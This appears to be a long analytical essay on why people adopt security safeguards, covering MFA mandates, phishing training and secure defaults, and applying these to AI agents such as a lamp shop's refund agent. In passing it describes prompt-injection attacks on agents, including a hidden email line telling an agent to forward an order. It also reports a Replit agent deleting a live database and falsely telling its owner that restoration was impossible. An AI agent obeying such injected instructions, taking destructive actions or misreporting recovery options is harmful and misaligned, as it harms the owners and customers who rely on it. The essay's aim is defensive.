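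Google had to enrol the 150 million accounts in stages, so it could have avoided both problems with little extra work by choosing at random which eligible accounts went first and counting break-ins among those still waiting. Without that comparison, the 50% is good evidence that a default can reach a huge number of people, but only a rough guide to how many break-ins it prevented.

There is stronger evidence that MFA itself works. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied Microsoft's business accounts over five months of 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample of accounts with suspicious activity, from which Meyer and colleagues estimated that attackers got into 1.0071% of accounts without MFA and 0.0079% of accounts with it, a rate 99.22% lower. Some of that difference may come from other precautions, since an employer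 that sets up MFA probably takes those too. Those precautions matter less in a second test, which covered 7,861 accounts with MFA where attackers already had the password and tried to use it. MFA stopped 98.6% of those attacks.

Google's 50% may be lower because its users already had some of the protection. Google explains in *An Overview of Google's Commitment to Secure by Design* that it asks for a second proof of identity whenever a sign-in looks unusual, even if the user has never enrolled. Enrolment would then stop only some of the attacks that these checks had missed. Most users could also turn MFA off again, and TechTarget found many asking how on Google's help pages.

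By late 2024 Google had enrolled more than 400 million accounts this way. It hasn't published how many people turned MFA off, which would be the best evidence of why they hadn't used it before. If nearly everyone kept it, few can have objected strongly, and most had probably never got round to it or never thought about it. An opt-out rate of a third would suggest that the daily effort was a much more important reason.

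### GitHub's requirement

GitHub went further, announcing in May 2022 that everyone who contributed code would have to use MFA by the end of 2023. GitHub's *Software security starts with the developer* put MFA use at the time at about 16.5% of active users, and at 6.44% on npm, its public registry of JavaScript packages. The requirement was largely meant to protect other people, since an attacker who takes over a programmer's account can add malicious code to software that thousands of others install.

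GitHub introduced its MFA requirement one group at a time, starting with the accounts that could do the most damage. According to GitHub's *Raising the bar for software security* (2022), the groups included people who had published packages, administrators of organisations, and contributors to roughly the four million most important projects. GitHub didn't tell users which group they were in. After each group, it planned to check how many people had set up MFA, how many had lost access and how many had asked for help before deciding the size and timing of the next.

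GitHub's *Raising the bar for software security* (2023) describes how the company introduced its MFA requirement. Users got an email about 45 days before the deadline, and weekly banners reminded them of it. After the deadline, GitHub prompted them to turn on MFA on their first visit each day. They could postpone for up to a week, and then couldn't use the site until they had turned it on. That week started at their first sign-in after the deadline, so people returning from a holiday weren't locked out. GitHub checked 28 days after setup that the second factor still worked, and anyone who had set it up wrongly could fix it while still signed in.

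GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* reports that nearly 95% of the code contributors who received the requirement in 2023 turned on MFA. That is a share of the people GitHub had told to comply, while the earlier figure of 16.5% is a share of all active users, so the two figures don't show how much uptake rose across GitHub. Among all active contributors, including people who only commented on other people's projects, the number with MFA rose by 54%.

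An invented example shows how these figures fit together. Suppose a site has 1,000 active users and 165 of them have MFA. The site requires another 95 to use it, and 90 comply. Compliance is about 95%, and the number of users with MFA has risen by about 55%, but total uptake is only 25.5%. GitHub's real total may be quite different, because its 2022 and 2024 figures may not define "active" in the same way. GitHub still tells users on its help pages that they don't have to turn on MFA if they never received a notice.

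GitHub expected more requests for help, but requests about MFA fell by a third. It credits work it did beforehand, such as redesigning the setup pages and offering a wider choice of second factors. Users also became 47% more likely to register at least two kinds of second factor, so those who lost a phone could still get into their accounts with another. By GitHub's count, the check after 28 days helped 25% of users repair a faulty setup.

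A drop in requests for help doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people lost their accounts. GitHub also let locked-out users detach their email address from the old account and start a new one, and those who did may never have asked for help. A count of accounts that became inactive after the deadline would be more informative.

### What developers thought of the rule

Kruzikova, Suchanek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 open-source developers in June 2023, during the rollout, for *What Johnny thinks about using two-factor authentication on GitHub*. Only about half knew about the rollout, but most supported it. Of the 110, 98 favoured or leaned towards requiring a second proof on a new device, while 75 felt the same about asking for one again after 28 days. Developers apparently minded a check more when nothing unusual had prompted it.

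The survey respondents weren't typical GitHub users. The researchers recruited them at a software conference in Brno, and 68% already had MFA. Kružíková reports in *Open source authentication exposed* that most of those had used it for more than a year, so the rule hadn't changed anything for them. Some of the others were strongly against it, and one called MFA "nonsense". The survey can't show how people felt if they turned on MFA only because they had to, although the rule was meant for them.

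*Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development* (Peruma, Choy and colleagues, 2026) found a similar attitude among 75 npm package developers. They favoured MFA and automatic scans over human code review, and wanted stronger account protection. They were less patient with tools that raise too many alarms, and only 40% were satisfied with the security tools available. The 75 responses came from 1,000 invitations, and people who care about security were probably more likely to answer.

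Nobody has compared a prompt, a default and a requirement on the same people. GitHub's 95% is far above Facebook's 1.7%, but Facebook users could ignore a prompt without consequence, while programmers stood to lose access to their work. A requirement also works whatever a person's reason for not having MFA, so we can't tell from the 95% whether programmers had been ignorant, busy or unconcerned about harm to others.

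### What carries over to agents

MFA works the same way for everyone. Users prove who they are and then carry on with their task, so a bank and a lamp shop can use the same phone app. Restrictions on an agent, however, depend on its job. A rule that no agent may send money wouldn't affect someone whose agent drafts advertisements, but it would stop the lamp shop's agent from issuing refunds.

Rules about MFA also tend to leave out programs, which have no phone to receive a code. Google Cloud encouraged MFA for years before it began requiring it in stages in 2025. *Mandatory MFA is coming to Google Cloud* (Upadhyay, 2024) describes the stages. Google Cloud says that service accounts, which programs use, are exempt. The requirement therefore doesn't affect an agent that runs under a service account, or an attacker who has stolen the account's key.

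Attackers exploited a similar gap on npm. Developers who wanted a program to publish their packages could create a token, a kind of key, that skipped MFA. An attacker with a leaked token could use it to create more tokens or add a new person to the project. GitHub first limited how long these tokens last. Since October 2025, new tokens that can change packages expire after seven days by default and 90 days at most, as GitHub announced in *Strengthening npm security* (2025).

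Under GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026), the tokens can no longer manage accounts or projects, and from about January 2027 they won't be able to publish either. A program will still be able to prepare a new version, but a person will have to release it with MFA.

The lamp shop's owner could confirm larger refunds the same way, with a code from her phone. The agent might still prepare a refund in response to a dishonest email, but it couldn't send the money without her code. She would still have to read each refund before confirming it. Golla and colleagues note that people who get used to approving login requests on their phones may approve an attacker's too.

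The burden of MFA depends heavily on how often the owner has to use it. *S3C2 Summit 2023-11* (2024) describes an industry meeting where one company estimated that MFA added about eight seconds each time a programmer uploaded code. Participants preferred to require it at login but not for minor actions. If the owner spent eight seconds on MFA for each of 50 replies a day, and her time is worth $30 an hour, it would cost her about $1,200 a year. Using it for one large refund a week would cost her less than $4 a year.

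Safeguards on agents can also block legitimate work, much as MFA can lock people out of their own accounts. Golla and colleagues cite a survey of 4,275 people at Brigham Young University, a year after it made MFA compulsory, in which half had been unable to get into their accounts at least once. A person who can't log in knows immediately, but the owner of an agent that was wrongly stopped may find out only when a customer complains that a refund never came. A platform that imposes a limit on agents would therefore have even more reason than GitHub to check a few weeks later whether the limit was causing trouble.

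People can also comply with a rule in a way that gives them little protection. Codes sent by text message count as MFA, but in research that Google cites, they stopped 99% of mass phishing and only 66% of targeted attacks. A criminal can set up a fake login page that asks for both the password and the code, and this works just as well on codes from an app. Peruma and colleagues report that in September 2025 attackers phished one npm developer and put malicious code into 18 popular packages. According to Help Net Security's *After Shai-Hulud, GitHub tightens npm publishing security*, GitHub now plans to phase out such codes on npm and move people to security keys and similar methods that a fake page can't copy.

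Weak compliance would be even easier with agents. If a platform required every builder to set a daily refund limit, one could choose $200 and another $1 million, and both would count towards uptake. The platform could set the limit itself, but then it would have to know what each shop sells.

Some people will leave rather than comply. GitHub doesn't say what happened to the roughly 5% who hadn't turned on MFA, but programmers would find it hard to leave a site that holds years of their work and is used by all their collaborators. A builder has less to lose by leaving a hosted service. If it insists on limits that get in her way, she can install OpenClaw on a rented server, where no platform can lock her out for refusing. But her payment company still handles every refund, and it could require a limit wherever the agent runs.

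## Warnings, training and staged attacks

A platform that doesn't want to impose limits on builders can still try to change what they know, notice or feel. Facebook's best prompt for multi-factor authentication (MFA) got only about 1.7% of users to click, but those users were reading their news feeds. People respond much more often when they see a request while working on the thing that needs protection.

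### Asking programmers for security

The best evidence comes from experiments on storing passwords. A website should put each password through a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse, so that a thief who copies the database doesn't get the passwords. In two studies, the second of which was *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018) had 40 computer science students program the sign-up process for a university social network. Of the 20 students who were told to store the passwords securely, 14 tried and 12 succeeded. Of the 20 who weren't told, two tried and neither succeeded.

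Many of the students who left passwords unprotected said they would have taken more care if they had been working for a company. To test this, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues posed as a start-up that had lost its developer and hired 43 freelancers to finish its photo-sharing site (*If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, 2019). Yardim, Serafini and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 80 freelancers, who knew it was a study and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT (*The AI tool can't make it any worse*, 2026). The table counts the people whose first submission hashed the passwords, leaving out one freelancer who had guessed that the start-up was a research project.

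| Participants | Asked to store passwords securely | Not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Freelancers hired by the "start-up" | 13 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
| Freelancers free to use AI assistants | 30 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

One sentence in the instructions raised the share of people who stored passwords securely by 43 to 60 percentage points. These figures are based on the code people wrote, which can differ greatly from what they say they would do. Of the 40 freelancers whom Yardim and colleagues asked for security, 31 said they would have stored the passwords securely without being asked, but only six of the 40 who weren't asked did so. Builders' answers to a survey about whether they would protect their agents are probably just as unreliable.

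Most of the freelancers could add protection once someone mentioned it. Yardim and colleagues told 41 people that their first version was insecure, and 33 of them ended up hashing the passwords, though some used weak methods. The other eight lacked the knowledge to do this. They used Base64, an easily reversed way of rewriting text in different characters, and several thought it was encryption.

AI assistants didn't remove the need to ask. In Yardim and colleagues' smaller study of students, ChatGPT recommended a hash function to one student in the middle of an answer about something else, and the student copied every suggestion except that one.

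Cost and responsibility may explain some of this. A freelancer does what the client pays for, and other people suffer if the passwords leak. One freelancer asked the "start-up" for another €20 to add security. When the job offer mentioned security, 11 of 31 freelancers accepted it for €100, compared with 14 of 20 for €200. Asking for security may have worked partly because it made security part of the job, not because it reminded freelancers of a danger.

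The lamp shop's owner has no client to ask her about security. She instructs a coding agent herself, and she will ask it for security only if she thinks of it. A platform could fill the client's role by asking her, when she connects her payment account, for the largest refund her automation should ever issue. She could answer without having heard of prompt injection.

Software could also add a security instruction to whatever the builder types. According to *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), Bruni and colleagues found that putting a short one before each prompt cut flaws in code from GPT-4o, now an old model, by up to 56%. This would improve the code without changing what the builder knows or feels.

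None of the password experiments tested whether the effect lasts. Someone who protects passwords because one client asked may leave them unprotected for the next.

### Warnings during the work

A warning can appear at the moment a programmer does something unsafe. Gorski and colleagues tested this in 2018 in an online experiment with 53 GitHub users, some of whom got a warning from the programming tool with instructions for fixing the problem. Naiakshina and colleagues report that 73% of the people who saw the warning improved their insecure code. Some of them might have done so without the warning, so the 73% doesn't measure its effect, but the experiment did measure the code people wrote.

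Coding agents already give a weaker kind of warning when they leave a comment beside insecure code, as some did in the audit of vibe-coded applications. A builder who doesn't read code will never see that comment. The warning would be much harder to miss if the agent stopped and offered to fix the flaw.

Warnings like this help builders who aren't paying attention or don't know about a particular flaw. They are harder to design for prompt injection, because the builder makes no obvious mistake at any one step. The lamp shop's owner connects a mailbox, then an order database, then a payment account, and each connection is reasonable on its own. The danger comes from the combination, so the platform would have to warn her at the step that completes it.

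It also couldn't warn her at every step. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) cautions that constantly prompting developers to work securely risks "security fatigue".

### Telling people about a flaw in their own system

A builder who knows about attacks may still assume that her own system is safe. That is harder to assume once someone tells her that her control panel is open to the internet. Researchers have sent very large numbers of such warnings to the owners of websites and servers.

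For *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), researchers sent 35,832 reports about vulnerable websites and compared the results with those of a control group. The reports had a statistically significant but marginal effect. After a month, attackers could still exploit 74.5% of the applications.

The main problem was delivery, as only 5.8% of the reports reached anyone. When an owner read one, the chance of a fix was about 40%, so probably only about 2.3% of the reports were both read and followed by a fix. Yet roughly a quarter of the applications were no longer exploitable after a month, so most of the repairs must have had some other cause. Without a control group, the researchers could easily have credited their messages with all the repairs.

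Later notification campaigns had similar problems. According to *Make notifications great again*, the sender may be unable to identify the right person, or the recipient may distrust, overlook or misunderstand the message. In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) contacted thousands of parties to find out which features of a message matter most. In *Didn't You Hear Me?*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues targeted more than 24,000 domains because earlier campaigns had left the vast majority of systems unpatched. In *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2021) report that owners often didn't think the problem was important.

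Going through the company that hosts a website doesn't solve this. *Behind the Curtain* (2025) found that many hosting providers don't closely monitor abuse or make customers fix flaws, partly because they have so many customers. In *Tell Me You Fixed It*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) concluded that it was hard both to reach people and to give them a reason to act. They also tested a stronger measure, quarantining the vulnerable system until its owner repaired it.

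A platform that hosts agents can reach builders much more easily than these researchers could, because it can put the message on its login page. If every builder read it and 40% acted, that would be about 17 times the 2.3%. The real figure would probably be below 40%, because people who open a stranger's security report are likely to be more careful than average. Owners of self-hosted agents would be as hard to reach as website owners, because someone who scans the internet for open OpenClaw panels finds the machine's address but not its owner's contact details.

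Makers of agent software have also been slow to respond. For *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), researchers reported prompt injection flaws to the makers of 63 applications that run email agents. Eighteen acknowledged the problem, as did all four makers of the underlying frameworks, but none of the acknowledged flaws had a fix by the time the paper came out. The study had no control group, and a flaw in how a model reads email may take longer to fix than a wrong setting. Even so, an owner who is careful with her own settings can still depend on a company that hasn't responded to a reported flaw.

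### What phishing training achieves

General training addresses ignorance, and most of the good evidence on it concerns phishing. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed a randomised experiment on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The employees got fake phishing emails in eight monthly rounds. Anyone who clicked on the link saw a training page if they were in one of the four training groups, or an error message if they were in the control group.

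Trained employees clicked about 17 fewer times per 1,000 emails than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients fell for a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% fell for one about vacation policy. By the end, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once. How recently someone had taken the compulsory annual security course made no significant difference.

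One reason is that people barely looked at the training. More than half of the sessions lasted under ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were about 19% less likely to fail later tests than those who started one and didn't finish. This may be partly because more diligent people finish more lessons, but that doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since finishing a static page of advice wasn't associated with better results.

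Vendors dispute the conclusion. Roger Grimes, who acknowledges his bias, works for KnowBe4, which supplied the hospital's annual course. In *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?*, he replies that such studies are limited and don't run training the way his company recommends, with tests at least once a month. The hospital, however, tested its staff roughly monthly. Grimes also says click rates among KnowBe4's customers fall from more than 30% to under 5%. But those customers have no control group, and the hospital's results show that a company could produce the same fall without teaching anyone anything, by sending the vacation email first and the Outlook email last.

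Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, found that training had no significant effect among 12,511 employees of a financial technology company. Their data don't establish the title's claim, because the company needed nearly everyone trained and the control group had only 462 people. About one in ten people clicked, so chance alone could move that group's rate by almost three percentage points either way, and the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 1.7 points. The two studies are compatible with a small benefit from training.

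The timing and audience of a lesson may matter more than its content. The University of South Florida's *Falling for “fake” phishing* (2025) describes three experiments on thousands of students, in which feedback sent to everyone after a phishing test worked better than an immediate lesson given only to those who clicked. The benefit lasted for months, but the university's account doesn't include its size. KnowBe4 supplied software and funding.

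The effects of other training fade faster. In the research Ho and colleagues review, gains on security quizzes had disappeared after four or five months in some studies and after one month in another. They also describe a study in which trained employees did no better than employees who only got an email warning them of consequences if they failed again, so the main benefit may come from the reminder.

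The effect of phishing training has to last as long as the threat does, because people must stay alert every day. A builder needs to worry only long enough to set a refund cap, so a reminder that fades within a month could be enough. Teaching the lamp shop's owner to recognise malicious emails would be much less useful, because her agent reads her emails for her.

### Attacking one's own agent

A staged attack is a harmless attack on a builder's own agent that shows what a real attack would do. For example, the platform could email the lamp shop's agent a complaint about a broken lamp, with a hidden line telling it to forward an order to an outside address. The order is fake and the address belongs to the platform. If the agent obeys, the owner sees the email, the hidden line and the message her agent sent.

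Staged attacks could address several possible reasons for missing safeguards at once. An owner who had never heard of prompt injection would learn that it exists. One who had felt safe after two years without trouble would now have experienced an attack herself. She would recall it easily and find it hard to believe that attacks happen only to other people's agents. But a staged attack wouldn't help if she leaves a safeguard off because it takes too much time or because only her customers would bear the losses.

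She learns from the test how easily an attack would succeed, not how likely anyone is to try one. Suppose (the figures are invented) she thinks there is a 20% chance each year that someone will send her agent such an email, and that one agent in 17 obeys 90% of these emails while the rest obey 5%. Before the test, the chance that her agent would obey is therefore 10%, and the yearly risk is 2%. If it obeys the test email, then by Bayes' rule the chance that it would obey another rises to 50%, and the yearly risk rises to 10%. The $200 package of safeguards in the earlier example was worth buying if the yearly risk was above about 3.3%, so she should buy it after this result, although it wasn't worth buying before.

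Staged attacks on self-hosted agents would probably succeed often. Zheng and colleagues cite an evaluation by Shan and colleagues in which OpenClaw's default protections stopped an average of only 17% of attacks across 47 scenarios.

### How people react to failing a test

Simulated phishing is the closest thing to a staged attack that researchers have studied on a large scale, and the results give reason for caution. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 campaigns that a university ran on 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. Anyone who clicked went straight to a lesson. In the next campaign, 20% of them clicked again, compared with 9% of those who hadn't clicked.

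Most of that gap exists because some people always click more than others. After adjusting for this, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They suggest that failing a test without consequences can embolden people, who learn that they clicked and nothing bad happened. People can draw the same lesson from a near miss.

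The result doesn't contradict the small benefit at UC San Diego Health, where Ho and colleagues compared people who saw a lesson after clicking with people who saw an error page. At the university in Hydari's study, everyone who clicked got a lesson, so the effect of clicking without one is unknown.

The harm largely disappeared when the page used emotion or simple rules of thumb and when it explicitly asked people to report suspicious emails. Pages that pointed out the clues in the email made the harm slightly worse. However, each campaign had its own email and its own lesson, so these comparisons rest on at most 17 combinations, and other differences between the emails may explain part of the result.

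University of South Florida researchers warn that employees who get a lesson at the moment they fail a phishing test can feel exposed and become defensive. A staged attack on an agent fools the agent rather than its owner, which may help because she has less reason to defend herself. But she might just blame the model and switch to another one.

None of these experiments counted the safeguards that people later switched on for an agent. Kaur, van Eeten and colleagues (2021), in *Human Factors in Security Research*, found that only 48 of 557 papers on people and security from 2008 to 2018 dealt with those who build or run systems, so evidence on builders of any kind has long been scarce. A platform could test this by randomly assigning builders to get a written warning, a staged attack, or a staged attack with a button that sets a limit, then checking their settings after a week and after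 six months. It would need about 300 builders in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 30% uptake. It should also include builders whose agents passed the staged attack, since leaving them out would hide any false reassurance that passing gave them.

### When the agent passes

Ignoring the test email is only weak evidence that an agent is safe. In the invented example, the chance that the agent would obey the next such email falls from 10% to about 5.6%. An agent that obeys one malicious email in twenty will usually pass a single test, but if an attacker sends it 50 different ones, the chance that at least one works is about 92%, assuming each has an independent chance of success.

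A simple test can also miss staged attacks. Tan and colleagues, as summarised by Zheng and colleagues, found that planting instructions in the agent's own files over several steps succeeded 95.5% of the time against models that strongly resisted single malicious prompts.

A platform that tells an agent's owner "your agent passed" may therefore make the owner less careful. It could reduce this risk by also reporting what a successful attacker could do, whatever the test result. The lamp shop's owner would read that her agent ignored one hidden instruction, that it can still send unlimited amounts of money, and that she can set a limit now.

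### From alarm to a setting

Fear leads people to protect themselves only if they believe they can do something about the danger. Larios-Vargas and colleagues draw on two ideas from the psychologist Albert Bandura's work: self-efficacy, a person's belief that she can carry out an action, and response efficacy, her belief that the action will reduce the threat. An owner who has neither belief and watches her agent give away an order may just feel worse, or may decide that every agent is hopeless and stop thinking about the threat.

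A button labeled "limit refunds to $50" would help with the first belief. The platform could help with the second by rerunning the test after she presses it. The test email would ask for a $400 refund on an imaginary order. The agent might obey again, but the payment system would block the refund. She would then have seen the safeguard work, which almost never happens with protection against rare attacks.

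Zheng and colleagues had a similar aim in writing their guide for non-technical OpenClaw users. The guide lists steps to take against each of seven risks and comes with an add-on that makes many of the changes automatically. This removes much of the effort, but users must first install the add-on, and installing add-ons is one of the things the guide warns them about.

The builder's worry will fade, as homeowners' worry did after floods. Repeating the test is the obvious remedy, but she could get used to it and respond less. Ho and colleagues found no sign of this with monthly emails, as employees completed 23% of their first training sessions and 24% of later ones. But those rates were low from the start, so employees had little enthusiasm to lose.

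Frequent tests could also teach the owner to ignore real alarms. If the yearly chance of a harmful attack is 5% and the platform runs a test every month, she will go through about 240 tests for each real attack. If she assumes that any alarm is a drill, she will almost always be right. Testing only when she sets up the agent or connects a new account would mean far fewer tests, and each would come when she already has the settings open.

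## Defaults, platform rules and liability for agent safeguards

Some measures can protect a builder who never thinks about attacks. A safeguard may be on by default, the platform may refuse to publish her work without it, or the law may impose liability for omitting it. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) quotes Zvi of the security company Red Access: "I don't think it's feasible to educate the whole world around security." Zvi's mother builds apps with the coding tool Lovable, and Zvi doubts she will think about who should have access to what.

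### Why people keep a default, and when they don't

A secure default is a protective setting that is on unless the builder turns it off. People keep defaults partly because they never get round to deciding, and partly because changing a setting takes effort, especially for someone who doesn't know where to look. Many also treat a default as advice, assuming the company chose it for a reason. Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies of defaults in 2019 and found a fairly large average effect, though it varied widely and was stronger when people saw the default as a recommendation.

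Implied advice can also mislead. If the lamp shop's payment connection comes with no refund limit, the owner may conclude that shops like hers don't need one.

A default safeguard fails when it interferes with legitimate work. Suppose the platform caps refunds at $50 and a customer returns a $180 chandelier. The cap blocks the refund, the customer complains, and the owner opens the settings for the first time. If she can only turn the cap on or off, she will turn it off and, out of inertia, leave it off. Letting her raise it to $200 solves her problem and keeps some protection. If refunds are also limited to 20 a day, an attacker could take at most $4,000 a day instead of emptying the account.

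### Stricter settings that broke working automations

The workflow platform n8n tightened its defaults in version 2.0, released in December 2025. Code inside a workflow now runs in an isolated environment and can't read the server's environment variables, where people often keep keys. According to n8n's *v2.0 Breaking changes*, steps that handle files can reach only one folder, and the Execute Command step, which runs any command on the server, is off. n8n names no incident as the reason. It had been collecting such changes since July 2023 but saved them for a major version because they could break users' workflows.

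In *Execute Command Node has removed*, a post on n8n's forum, the user usmanrehmani complained that losing the Execute Command step had blocked several automations. Someone replied with a setting from n8n's documentation that turns every disabled step back on. The documentation also mentions turning on only the step a user needs, but it spells out the broader setting, so that one is easier to copy.

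Another user in the thread wished for a "Babysitter Mode: On/Off" and pointed out that people could get Claude or Codex to change the settings for them. Defaults that rely on effort are weaker as a result, because a builder who couldn't edit a server's configuration can now ask an agent to do it. But opting out isn't always easy. In *Unable to re-enable Execute Command node in n8n 2.0*, someone tried a different setting and the node stayed disabled. n8n's announcement gives no figure for how many people restored the old behavior.

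Supabase hosts databases for many AI-built apps. By default, its automatic web interface could reach every new table in a project's main area, so protection depended on row-level security, the rules that decide which rows each visitor can see. In 2025 the company turned row-level security on by default for tables created in its dashboard, according to Supabase (2026). That default didn't cover tables that AI tools created by other routes, but Supabase offered a way to protect those too and emailed the owners of unprotected tables.

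A second change covers every route. Since May 30, 2026, the interface can't reach tables in new Supabase projects until someone grants access. Supabase scheduled the same change for existing projects for October 30, according to its *Tables not exposed to Data and GraphQL API automatically* (2026). The company's reason is that people used to review each new table, while agents now create many that nobody reviews. It cites no incident and gives no figure for opt-outs. Tables that were already exposed stay exposed unless their owners act.

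An agent trying to clear an error could undo the new default for a table without anyone having decided who should see the data. When an app can't reach a table, the error message includes the exact command that would grant access, so that an agent can fix the problem itself. In Supabase's example, the command lets visitors who haven't logged in read the table. Row-level security would still limit what they saw, but only if it was turned on and its rules were correct.

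### Defaults that save work

Builders have less reason to turn off a safeguard that saves them effort. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* describes a sandbox where the company's coding agent can run commands without asking for approval but can't access the network. Users can instead approve every action themselves, which takes more work. OpenAI says the default sandbox in Codex also blocks network access unless the user enables it.

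The code editor Zed now stops its agent by default from making network requests or writing outside the project's folders. The agent can request a particular permission if it needs more access, and give a reason. It can't request permission to write to one sensitive folder, because programs placed there could run outside the sandbox. An exception for one task is much safer than a switch that removes every limit, though the user still has to understand the request. None of the three companies' descriptions includes the number of users who loosened the sandbox or an incident that led to it.

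The best opt-out figures come from Claude Code, whose old default was to ask for approval. Anthropic reports that by mid-2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the program to stop asking about commands. This counts people who clicked "don't ask again" once along with those who switched off every check, so it overstates how many rejected the default altogether. Still, it shows that people can use a safeguard much less than its default setting suggests.

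On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated check lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. In the experiment where paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, the automated check blocked 89%. Auto mode also sets aside any rule that would let the agent run any command, so broad permissions a user granted earlier don't weaken the new default. Users who had already chosen another default keep it, though some get a one-time prompt to switch.

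The evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In an outside company's test of prompt injection, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. Only about one in a thousand succeeded with permission checks bypassed, so nearly all the protection came from the models themselves. The testers had tuned their attacks to an older model, whereas a criminal could tune them to a current one.

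### Separating the agent from live data

In July 2025 an agent on the app-building platform Replit accidentally deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business SaaStr. At the time, Replit used the same database for testing and live data, according to heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database*. Lemkin restored a backup, though the agent had told him this was impossible. The database belonged to a demonstration app, but he lost about 100 hours of work.

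SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* criticizes Replit for having no way to enforce a freeze on changes, so a user could only tell the agent to stop. Koul, Moss and colleagues (2026) also distinguish suggestions from enforced rules in *The VibeSec Reckoning*. An AI tool had advised their team at the consultancy Thoughtworks to make a storage folder public, claiming that every company did it. They recommend automatic checks that reject unsafe work, and templates with safe settings for builders without technical training.

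Replit then separated the test database from the live one. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* presents this as a response to the backlash, but heise reports that Replit's chief executive said the rollout had already started, so the incident may only have sped it up.

Replit's *Development and production* now says that the agent can't modify the live database but can read a copy. The owner can edit live data by hand, and changes to the database's structure take effect only when she publishes them. On Replit's current system, publishing an app whose test database contains data automatically creates a separate live database. Nearly all of these published apps should therefore have one, though Replit gives no figure.

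This rule covers the agent that builds an app, not agents that run inside it. If the lamp shop ran its refund agent as a Replit app, that agent would still need to change live orders. The separation also wouldn't protect an outside database if the owner gave the building agent the password to it.

### Rules before publishing

A platform can add checks and still leave responsibility with its customers, as Lovable has done. *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database of software flaws, says that weak access rules let strangers read or change the databases of sites Lovable had generated. Lovable disputes the entry on the grounds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that more than 170 Lovable apps exposed sensitive data because of incorrect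 settings.

Lovable already offered a scan before publishing that drew on Supabase's own checks, according to its *Secure vibe coding*. On June 1, 2026, it replaced a scan that took several minutes with an automatic one that takes 10 to 15 seconds (Lovable, 2026). Axios had reported on leaking apps less than four weeks earlier, but Lovable's announcement doesn't mention this. The quick scan covers database settings but doesn't read the app's code for logic flaws. An optional scan that takes two to four minutes does read the code. A page that shows customer records without checking who requested them could therefore pass the quick scan.

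Builders can usually publish even when the scan finds a critical problem. Lovable lets workspace administrators block this, but the block is on by default only for new Enterprise workspaces, whose owners are probably the most likely to employ security staff. Replit's *Project security center* describes a similar setting. The *Security scanner* on Sticklight, a smaller platform, flags critical problems but never blocks publishing.

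Lovable says that in its tests, builders ignored about 20% fewer findings when it remembered their earlier responses. It hasn't said how often people press "publish anyway". That figure would show whether a warning at the time of publishing is enough.

Publishing rules also don't cover work that nobody formally publishes. Zhang and colleagues interviewed 28 developers in China, and 11 said their products got little or no legal or regulatory checking, largely because they shared them in informal communities instead of app stores. The lamp shop's agent isn't formally published either, so a platform would have to require a limit when the owner connects her payment account.

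### Insurers' conditions

Insurers can require a safeguard as a condition of cover, as many already do with multi-factor authentication (MFA). They have good reason to choose safeguards that prevent claims, and they can charge less to builders who use them. But they often have to rely on the applicant's own answers on a form. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a policy held by the manufacturer International Control Services after a ransomware attack, alleging that the company had overstated its use of MFA. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. An insurer that checks the answers only after a loss can penalize a false statement, but it is too late to prevent the attack.

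An insurer could ask the platform to confirm each month that the refund cap on a shop's agent is on. But the insurer would have little reason to insist on a limit that protects only the shop's customers, unless those customers could claim compensation from the shop.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and devices that businesses supply commercially in the EU. A shop owner who only runs an agent for her own business has no manufacturer's duties under it. If she sells the agent to other shops as a program they install, she becomes its manufacturer. Companies that supply installable coding agents or workflow tools probably count as manufacturers too.

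A service that runs entirely on the web generally falls outside the Act, unless an installed product needs that service to work. Lovable may therefore have fewer duties for its website than the maker of a desktop tool that does the same job. The Act also exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, and it puts lighter duties on organisations that support open-source projects intended for commercial use.

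Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most other duties start on December 11, 2027, when products must come with secure default settings and without known exploitable flaws. Manufacturers must then also provide security updates, normally for at least five years, and make them automatic by default where that suits the product. The largest fines are €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Standards bodies and regulators will have to decide whether an agent that can issue unlimited refunds has a secure default, because the Act doesn't specify this.

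Data protection law already applies to the shop. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a business must protect personal data in proportion to the risk, whether an employee or an agent handles it, and people harmed by a violation can claim compensation.

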